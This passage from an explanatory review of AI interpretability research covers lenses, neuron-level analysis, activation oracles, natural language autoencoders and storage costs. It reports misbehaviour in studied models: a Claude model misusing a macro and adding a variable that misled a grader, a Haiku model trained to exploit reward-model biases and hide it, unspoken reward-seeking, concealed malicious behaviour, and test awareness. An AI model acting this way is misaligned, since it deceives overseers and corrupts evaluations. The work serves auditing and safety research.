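In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens often returned words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. While the model counted to five, the readings included "halfway" and "done". Other readings showed it recognising a bug in code and flagging a search result as a prompt injection, which is text planted to override a model's instructions. In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "panic" appeared even when Claude's written output contained nothing similar. The readings sometimes included "fake" or "fictional",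 and when the researchers removed the corresponding representations, Claude could show malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed.

When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions more broadly, Claude still wrote fluently and understood its input but had trouble with more complex internal reasoning, so the directions play a part in that reasoning. The team compares this small set of reportable representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the human brain, but takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

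The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it just shows the next word. Unlike an attribution graph, it also can't show how the model arrived at a concept.

Outsiders can check the method on open models because it needs only weights, gradients and a modest set of prompts. Neuronpedia hosts readings for several of these models. Nanda's commentary, which Anthropic published with the paper, includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure to replicate on a much smaller and older model. A model as weak as GPT-2 may do little of the silent reasoning that the lens is meant to detect, so the failure is more informative about where the method applies than about Claude.

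Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They found that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. J++ groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group and combines the tables with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. In their tests, it recovered intermediate steps more reliably than the original. They have released the code and lenses, with a demonstration on Qwen 3.6 27B.

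### The return to neurons

Transcoders and autoencoders exist because researchers had given up on reading the model's own units. An MLP's neurons are those units. In most current models, neuron $j$ computes one number from the MLP's input $x$ and adds a fixed vector $w_j$ to the residual stream in proportion to it:

$$a_j = \text{SiLU}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad m = \sum_j a_j\, w_j$$

SiLU is a smooth function that nearly shuts the neuron off when $g_j \cdot x$ is strongly negative. $a_j$ can be positive or negative because $u_j \cdot x$ can, so the neuron can push the residual stream along $w_j$ or in the opposite direction. Cammarata calls these directions the neuron's two poles and counts them separately.

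Early work found that neurons often matched recognisable concepts, but researchers later noticed some that seemed to respond to several unrelated ones. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic rated neurons in a tiny language model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

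Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He worked on the early image-model research and the OpenAI project, and now works at Goodfire. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models up to Kimi K3, but has not yet published the detailed evidence for them.

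Cammarata argues that most of the apparent mixtures grow out of ordinary generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron would think its triggers were unrelated. He also retrained the old image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and data the same. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

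The 90% figure depends on several judgement calls, as Cammarata acknowledges. One is how weak a response can be and still count, since neurons respond weakly to many more things than they respond to strongly. For example, one neuron responds strongly to mentions of the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In small samples, counting only strong activations raises the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures to about 97%. Another judgement call is whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing or two.

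*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, Goodfire, 2026) reports more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. With a starting loss of 2.0, for example, that increase would leave the correct token with about 94% of its earlier probability on average. So weak activations matter less than their number suggests, which supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong ones.

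The team also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they examined. Using only the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, so a vague description might do nearly as well. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. In another harder test, agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

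*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reached a compatible result by using the Jacobian lens to read neurons' output vectors rather than looking at what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judging by its inputs, the neuron seems to have two unrelated functions, and its automatic description doesn't mention John. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. That figure is about single occasions, so it doesn't confirm the 90%, which is about everything a neuron does.

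The same study found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a fact spread across many neurons can still be interpretable.

### Neurons as detectors and controls

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and steering models. They chose neurons in open-weight models using the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activate them most and their lens readings, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with their output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

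That is a better result than autoencoders achieved on similar tasks, given that neurons need no extra training. A probe is still the better detector when labelled examples are available, but neurons are more attractive without them.

Neurons also have an advantage for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because each neuron in the new version has a counterpart in the old one. Shone and Dunlap used this correspondence to help an auditor find hidden behaviours deliberately trained into models. They also tested "unlearning" methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

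### Readable parts, growing numbers

A circuit can be hard to follow even if every neuron in it is readable, because it may contain too many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

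| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold, to 286,000. Nobody can read that many neurons for each token, and even agents would have to choose which ones to read.

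The Goodfire figure from Tigges and colleagues also leaves out the shared expert, which processes every token. With it included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. The inneratom-ai team hasn't run that check on Goodfire's model or tested the 90% claim.

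These numbers apply to preserving the model's predictions in general, and explaining one answer may take far fewer neurons. According to inneratom-ai, researchers at Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model. Because these circuits don't need a transcoder, they avoid one source of error in attribution graphs.

All of this evidence comes from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether it holds for closed models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of it to transfer. If Cammarata's early results on Kimi K3 hold up, size alone is not the obstacle.

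### Why two leading teams changed priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal before most of this work on neurons appeared. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained the decision in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed that ambitious work, including their own, had achieved so little. They also thought most existing methods struggled with the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, long chains of thought and agents using tools over many steps.

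Their list of technical obstacles includes several that recur throughout this research. Concepts may be spread over several layers, learned dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Models designed to be interpretable from the start remain too expensive at frontier scale.

The team now favours concrete tasks, and recommends trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first and adding complexity only when those fail. Understanding a model can itself be the task, as when researchers train a hidden goal into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. The team also recommends setting a time limit on open-ended exploration (its own is two weeks) and then testing the findings on a task.

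Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had focused mainly on a long-term programme to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

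Lindsey prioritizes the needs of current safety work. Claude and other systems have attacked real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was computing when it did so. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes monitoring through text less reliable. Partial methods that work now are therefore more useful than a complete account that might come too late.

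Critics of the ambitious programme concede part of the case for continuing it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call it one bet among several, do not want it to stop and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. They argue only that the next researcher to join the field will probably achieve more by working on something else.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to choosing research by its expected benefits, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. A rule that work must produce benefits within ten years, the commenter says, might have excluded them. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both can be right about science in general without establishing which kind of work interpretability needs now.

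*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that the pragmatic approach expects work on a model's internals to beat prompting and reading outputs on the same tasks, even though it takes more resources. Work then survives if it wins on the task, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. Hidden-goal tests partly meet this objection because they reward finding out something true about the model, but they only cover behaviours that someone thought to train in.

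The neuron results strengthen the ambitious side's case because, if a model's own neurons are readable, researchers can do without a learned dictionary and avoid its reconstruction error. They would still have to deal with self-repair, unexplained attention and the length of agents' transcripts. Cammarata expects AI agents to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale that people could not manage, which might help with long transcripts but would not by itself explain why an attention head attends where it does.

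## Language models trained to read activations

People or AI agents still have to work out what each neuron, feature or circuit means. A newer approach is to train a language model to read activations and write about them in ordinary words. Anthropic already uses two kinds of these models to audit Claude. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, while natural language autoencoders describe an activation without being asked a question.

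### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for three open-weight models and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

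$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The oracle then finishes its computation as usual and generates an answer.

Training requires questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a system prompt that wasn't in the oracle's input, such as what tone it prescribed. Others were yes/no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3 8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

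The oracles were then tested on models fine-tuned to keep secrets. In the Taboo test, twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though the word appeared nowhere in the text and the oracle had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. The gap was smaller on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that followed hidden instructions, where the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. A method that used only prompts still did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

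Other users have had less success. The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle could hardly predict which of two answers a model was about to give (AUROC 0.55, where 0.5 is chance), and that it made up numbers when asked for the result of an arithmetic problem. The post also reports that the oracle answered more readily when given no activations at all, so a fluent answer doesn't show that the oracle used the activations. But it beat an ordinary language model at predicting neighbouring tokens in a chain of thought. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a useful check, which is to give the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and see whether its answers change.

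### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles can learn only from cases with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to train without them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A sparse autoencoder also reconstructs activations, but it uses a list of active features instead of a few paragraphs of English.

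If $h$ is the activation and $z$ a description that the verbaliser writes for it, training minimises the average reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

Here AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

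$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2\right]}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse, which typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation and gets a higher reward for those that produce better reconstructions. The reconstructor keeps training on the same descriptions. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

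The loss doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the finished NLAs used a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the first stage starts the descriptions off as another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking, which the team acknowledges introduces unknown biases. This starting point may also be part of why the descriptions sound plausible.

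### Planning in poetry

Anthropic's attribution graphs had already shown Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing a rhyme in advance. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku represented "rabbit" before it began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6, and the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times.

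To test whether this plan affected the output, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers used the difference as a steering vector at the line break. At a high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the second lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in Haiku when the NLA read the layer where the earlier work had located the plan, so the NLA for Opus may have read the wrong layer.

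A vector made from text about mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token, which made odd answers more common than a random vector did. The edit didn't name any number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public API.

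### From a description to a cause

NLAs have been most useful to Anthropic as a source of hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For one prompt that mentioned vodka, the NLA descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, and even before the word "vodka" appeared. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

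In another case, a deliberately broken tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's result.

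Both conclusions rest on evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA. Such evidence is harder to get for claims about a model's motives. When Claude Mythos Preview used a macro against instructions and added a variable stating that it hadn't, the NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning. The interpretation fits what the model did, but the descriptions are the main evidence for the motive.

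### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

A model with an implanted motive makes a fairer test because the researchers know the right answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes and avoided advising people to see a doctor.

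Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate this model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that Haiku knew about the biases and was exploiting them, not just list its odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of runs with an NLA. Without one, they succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

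The NLA's own training text didn't contain the fictional study, but the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned Haiku, which had already been trained on documents that did. The verbaliser could therefore use what the target had learned from them. A developer auditing its own model could also start the verbaliser from a copy of that model. The NLA didn't help agents find more of the odd habits. When agents could search the documents that contained the study, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

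A success rate of 12–15% is low for an audit. At 13%, ten independent runs have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report, but the auditor would still have to distinguish it from the wrong ones. The researchers could identify the correct reports in this test because they had planted the answer.

### Why the awareness scores are relative

NLAs, like probes, offer a measure of unspoken test awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to describe Opus 4.6's activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the descriptions. Anthropic reports awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

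Nobody can observe what Claude believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It was higher on many tests than in real use. In all six evaluations, it rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic never raised it in eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

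These checks support comparisons between conditions, but they don't make 26% the probability that Claude believed it was being tested, and the paper warns against that reading. As with the earlier oracle readings, the score also depends on how many tokens the researchers choose to describe, because a single positive description is enough for a positive result.

A low score doesn't rule out awareness of being tested either. On the blackmail test, the NLA descriptions showed less awareness than Claude expressed openly, apparently because they covered only 50 of several thousand tokens and missed the relevant passage. Even descriptions of tokens next to an open remark about testing didn't mention it. In the other direction, the measure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The researchers treat that 4% as roughly the noise floor.

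### The cost of reading a transcript

For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage took 1.5 days on sixteen H100 GPUs (576 GPU-hours) and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using the NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Reading a whole 10,000-token transcript therefore takes about 5 million generated tokens, which is roughly the point at which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical. Sampling 50 of the transcript's tokens reduces this to about 25,000 generated tokens but risks missing the important parts of the transcript.

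In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the computation by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. With 500 tokens per description, averaging over windows of 64 would reduce the 5 million tokens to about 78,000. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread across tokens. On Qwen3 8B, secret words became harder to recover as the windows grew, because they appeared mostly in descriptions from the start of the reply. Signs that the model had invented a fact became easier to find, until the window was longer than the invented passage.

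### Invented details and blind spots

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The general theme is right more often than the details. A description of a text about Korean historical records, for example, might correctly mention the Joseon dynasty but name a source the text never cites. Statements that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

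Bazzani and Mossing reduced these errors by adding a reward for statements that a judge model could verify. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, since a vague statement is seldom wrong. Applying it only in a final phase of 50 training steps improved accuracy with much less vagueness and hedging. But the judge can only check statements about the text and its likely continuation, so it neither rewards nor penalizes statements about the model's reasoning, which are the reason for using an NLA.

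Another problem with oracles is that the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording shifted scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction. In a test case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Oracles' answers also come without a measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task. The best method had the oracle score each answer on a list of possibilities, but an auditor looking for an unknown problem has no such list.

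What an NLA reveals can depend on the layer it reads. In the misaligned Haiku, explanations from an NLA just before the middle of the model included the motive. Those from an NLA two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but never the idea behind them. Bazzani and Mossing likewise found that some secret words were easier to recover from earlier layers than from the layer their NLA was trained on. Giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once helped recover those words and worked about as well or better on their other tests.

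Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model it will read can make it worse at reading that model. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B to hide a word and trained an oracle on each. For the models that hid their word but still gave hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen recovered the word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on the same model they were reading. The word could still be decoded from inside this last group of oracles, so they had the information but failed to report it. A likely reason is that the word's signal was present in every training example, so it never helped the oracle tell one answer from another.

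An auditor should therefore also try an oracle trained on an earlier version of the model without the suspected problem, if one exists. Not every reader misses such problems, since the output of the NLA for the misaligned Haiku did include the motive even though the NLA started from the same weights.

### Can the descriptions be trusted?

A high FVE shows that a description contains a lot of information about an activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a description can still be wrong. It may identify the activation despite its errors, just as directions that give the wrong colour for a house may still lead someone to it.

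Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can show whether the descriptions mean what a human reader takes them to mean. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back. Every reconstruction would stay the same, but a human reader would conclude the opposite of the truth. Paraphrasing and translation wouldn't expose the swap, because both would preserve it. There is a similar ambiguity in a model's output table, which outsiders can recover only up to an unknown change of coordinates.

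Denamganaï then tested the released NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B on about 95 real conversations each. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of it, then made eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. A judge model had to pick out the true one using only the NLA's description of one activation near the end. The score is the judge's gain over a baseline with a description from an unrelated conversation:

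$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{baseline}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A gain of 0% means the description was useless, and 100% means a perfect ranking. The judge gained 12% with Qwen's NLA and about 25% with Gemma's, compared with 92–100% when given the transcript. Descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58–74% for Qwen. With an activation oracle for Gemma, the judge gained 19%, no better than with the NLA, though the oracle received only a generic request to describe the text.

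Some of this loss may come from the activation rather than the verbaliser, since a single activation needn't preserve every detail of a conversation. In a second test, however, the information was in the activation. Denamganaï put hints into multiple-choice questions and reran the model without them to check whether they had caused its answers. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could recover little of this information.

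Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, reached a similar result with behaviour that nobody had planted. Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` cut the errors to 1 in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had caused the misreading. The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an agent to predict, from the transcript and a proposed edit, whether the behaviour would change.

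Giving the agent an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder didn't improve its predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 8B. The result held with agents based on three companies' models. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The agent already had the full transcript, a strong starting point, and it could not run experiments. An auditor normally can, and may use a description only to decide which experiment to try first, a benefit the study doesn't measure.

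More training won't necessarily close the gap. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, all scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about when a text was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, while reconstruction kept improving. Longer training may replace facts an auditor wants with others that help rebuild the activation. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results, too, better reconstruction didn't always come with more informative descriptions. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two Haiku models, but it did best on four of five tests of what the descriptions contained.

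It is also unclear whether training a reader is worthwhile. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, stored 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B with the text around each one, and let an agent search for those most similar to an unknown activation. The agent could average and subtract activations but had no trained reader. The agent matched or beat a released oracle and a sparse autoencoder at finding concepts and eliciting secrets. Its evidence is also easier to check, because a person can read the passages behind each conclusion.

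### What the open versions let outsiders test

Anthropic released NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B, each for a single layer, along with the training code. Neuronpedia hosts the two largest. Its default limit is 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens, according to Lin and Chanin's post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). At that rate, reading a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours, but researchers can run short experiments without their own hardware. Denamganaï ran all the tests described above on one AMD graphics processor.

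Outsiders have used these releases to test what else the verbalisers can read. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did arithmetic on activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", where the expected result is "queen". At the best token position, 80–87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The NLAs also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of their original models, and performance dropped noticeably only for Llama 70B.

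A language model trained to read activations, or verbaliser, can be used to examine what fine-tuning changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from those of fine-tuned versions that each hid a secret word, and gave the verbaliser the difference. The verbaliser identified the word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything. On models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, the method did better than one that used only the models' outputs, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models.

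Anyone with enough hardware can use the training code to build an NLA for a larger open model, and Neuronpedia accepts contributions. Nobody outside Anthropic can do this for Claude, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target model's weights and takes that model's activations as input. The strongest results came from Opus 4.6 and the misaligned Haiku, so outsiders can't repeat them on the same models.

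## Memory, storage and computing limits

A researcher with full access to an open model still needs hardware to run it and storage for the results. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 126 layers and a residual stream 16,384 numbers wide, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At two bytes per number, its 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB. An AI server with eight 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs) has only 640 GB of GPU memory, so Meta ran the model at this precision on two servers.

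### From one token to a transcript

One activation at one layer takes 32 KB. The rest is multiplication:

$$\begin{aligned}
16{,}384 \times 2 \text{ bytes} &\approx 32 \text{ KB per token and layer} \\
32 \text{ KB} \times 126 \text{ layers} &\approx 4.1 \text{ MB per token} \\
4.1 \text{ MB} \times 100{,}000 \text{ tokens} &\approx 413 \text{ GB}
\end{aligned}$$

An agent working on a long software task can easily produce a transcript of 100,000 tokens. The transcript's text takes about 400 KB, while its residual stream takes about 400 GB, a million times more.

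Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more data. OpenAI used 40 billion tokens for GPT-4. That many tokens would produce 1.3 petabytes (PB) of activations for one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, and 165 PB for all its layers. Meta's whole storage system for training Llama 3 held 240 PB. Google DeepMind has handled similar volumes of activations from much smaller models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports about 17 PB for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 PB for Gemma Scope 2, whose largest model has 27 billion parameters.

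The residual stream is also one of the smaller things to save. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of a transformer's internal objects. Attention weights take much more space for long transcripts because each attention head has one for every pair of tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads per layer, so the weights for the 100,000-token transcript would take about 1.3 terabytes per layer and 161 terabytes in total, even without the half that are always zero because tokens can't attend to later ones. Doubling the transcript's length doubles the size of the residual stream but quadruples the number of attention weights.

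### Ways to keep less

The simplest way to save space is to store only some layers or tokens. Storing one layer of the transcript takes 3.3 GB instead of 413 GB, but a researcher who picks the wrong layer may miss the concept. Sampling tokens is riskier. If the revealing passage is 200 tokens long, a random sample of 50 tokens has only a 10% chance of including any of it. Raising the chance to 95% requires about 1,500 tokens, which take up only 49 MB at one layer.

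Delisle and Tan report that the autoencoders in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out tokens that mark the start or end of a text. Qwen Scope, a similar collection for Qwen models, filters out very large activations without specifying the threshold, so Delisle and Tan had to try three. These autoencoders may not work on the kinds of activation their developers removed.

Researchers can also compute what they need while the model runs and discard the activations. A probe reduces 32 KB of activations to one score, so the scores for the whole transcript take 400 KB. A steering vector only requires a running sum for each set of prompts, which takes about 8 MB for all layers, however many prompts there are. The drawback is that researchers have to run the model again if they later want to try a new probe.

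That is often practical for one transcript. In training, Meta reached about 400 trillion operations per second on each GPU. At that rate, 16 GPUs would process 100,000 tokens in roughly 20 seconds, though real inference would probably be slower. Processing 40 billion tokens would take about 22,500 GPU-hours, or half that if the researcher only needs to run the model up to its middle layer.

Teams training autoencoders can store a model's activations or regenerate them for each training run. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* calculates that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. *Llama Scope* (2024) lacked the storage and disk speed for this, so it generated activations into a temporary buffer, shuffled them, and refilled the buffer whenever training had used half of it. This needs little disk space, but the model has to run again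 for every new training run unless several runs share the buffer. *Gemma Scope* also notes that limited or slow disks favour this approach.

Lower precision shrinks the model itself. Meta stored most MLP weights of Llama 3.1 405B in one byte instead of two, but left attention and the first and last layers unchanged. If all MLP weights outside those two layers were stored this way, the model would take about 485 GB and fit on one server. Its benchmark scores stayed high, but early versions occasionally produced corrupted responses because unusual tokens, such as dates, caused very large activations. Meta fixed this by capping a scaling factor, then compared quality scores for 100,000 responses and found almost no change. Similar quality doesn't guarantee similar activations, so researchers should test a probe on the version of the model that people use.

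Storing each activation value in one byte also halves the 413 GB, but a few massive activations can then wipe out most of the information unless the researcher handles them separately. For example, if the largest value in an activation is 1,000 and the format has 256 evenly spaced levels, the levels are about 8 apart and every value between -4 and 4 becomes zero.

A model can avoid repeated work by caching two short lists of numbers per layer for each token it processes. Attention uses these lists, called keys and values, when processing later tokens. In Llama 3.1 405B, they take about 52 GB for the transcript. With them in memory, a researcher can try a hundred changes to the agent's last step without reprocessing the first 99,000 tokens. A change near the beginning still requires recomputing nearly all of the cache, because later tokens' keys and values depend on the text before them.

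### Why fast software hides activations

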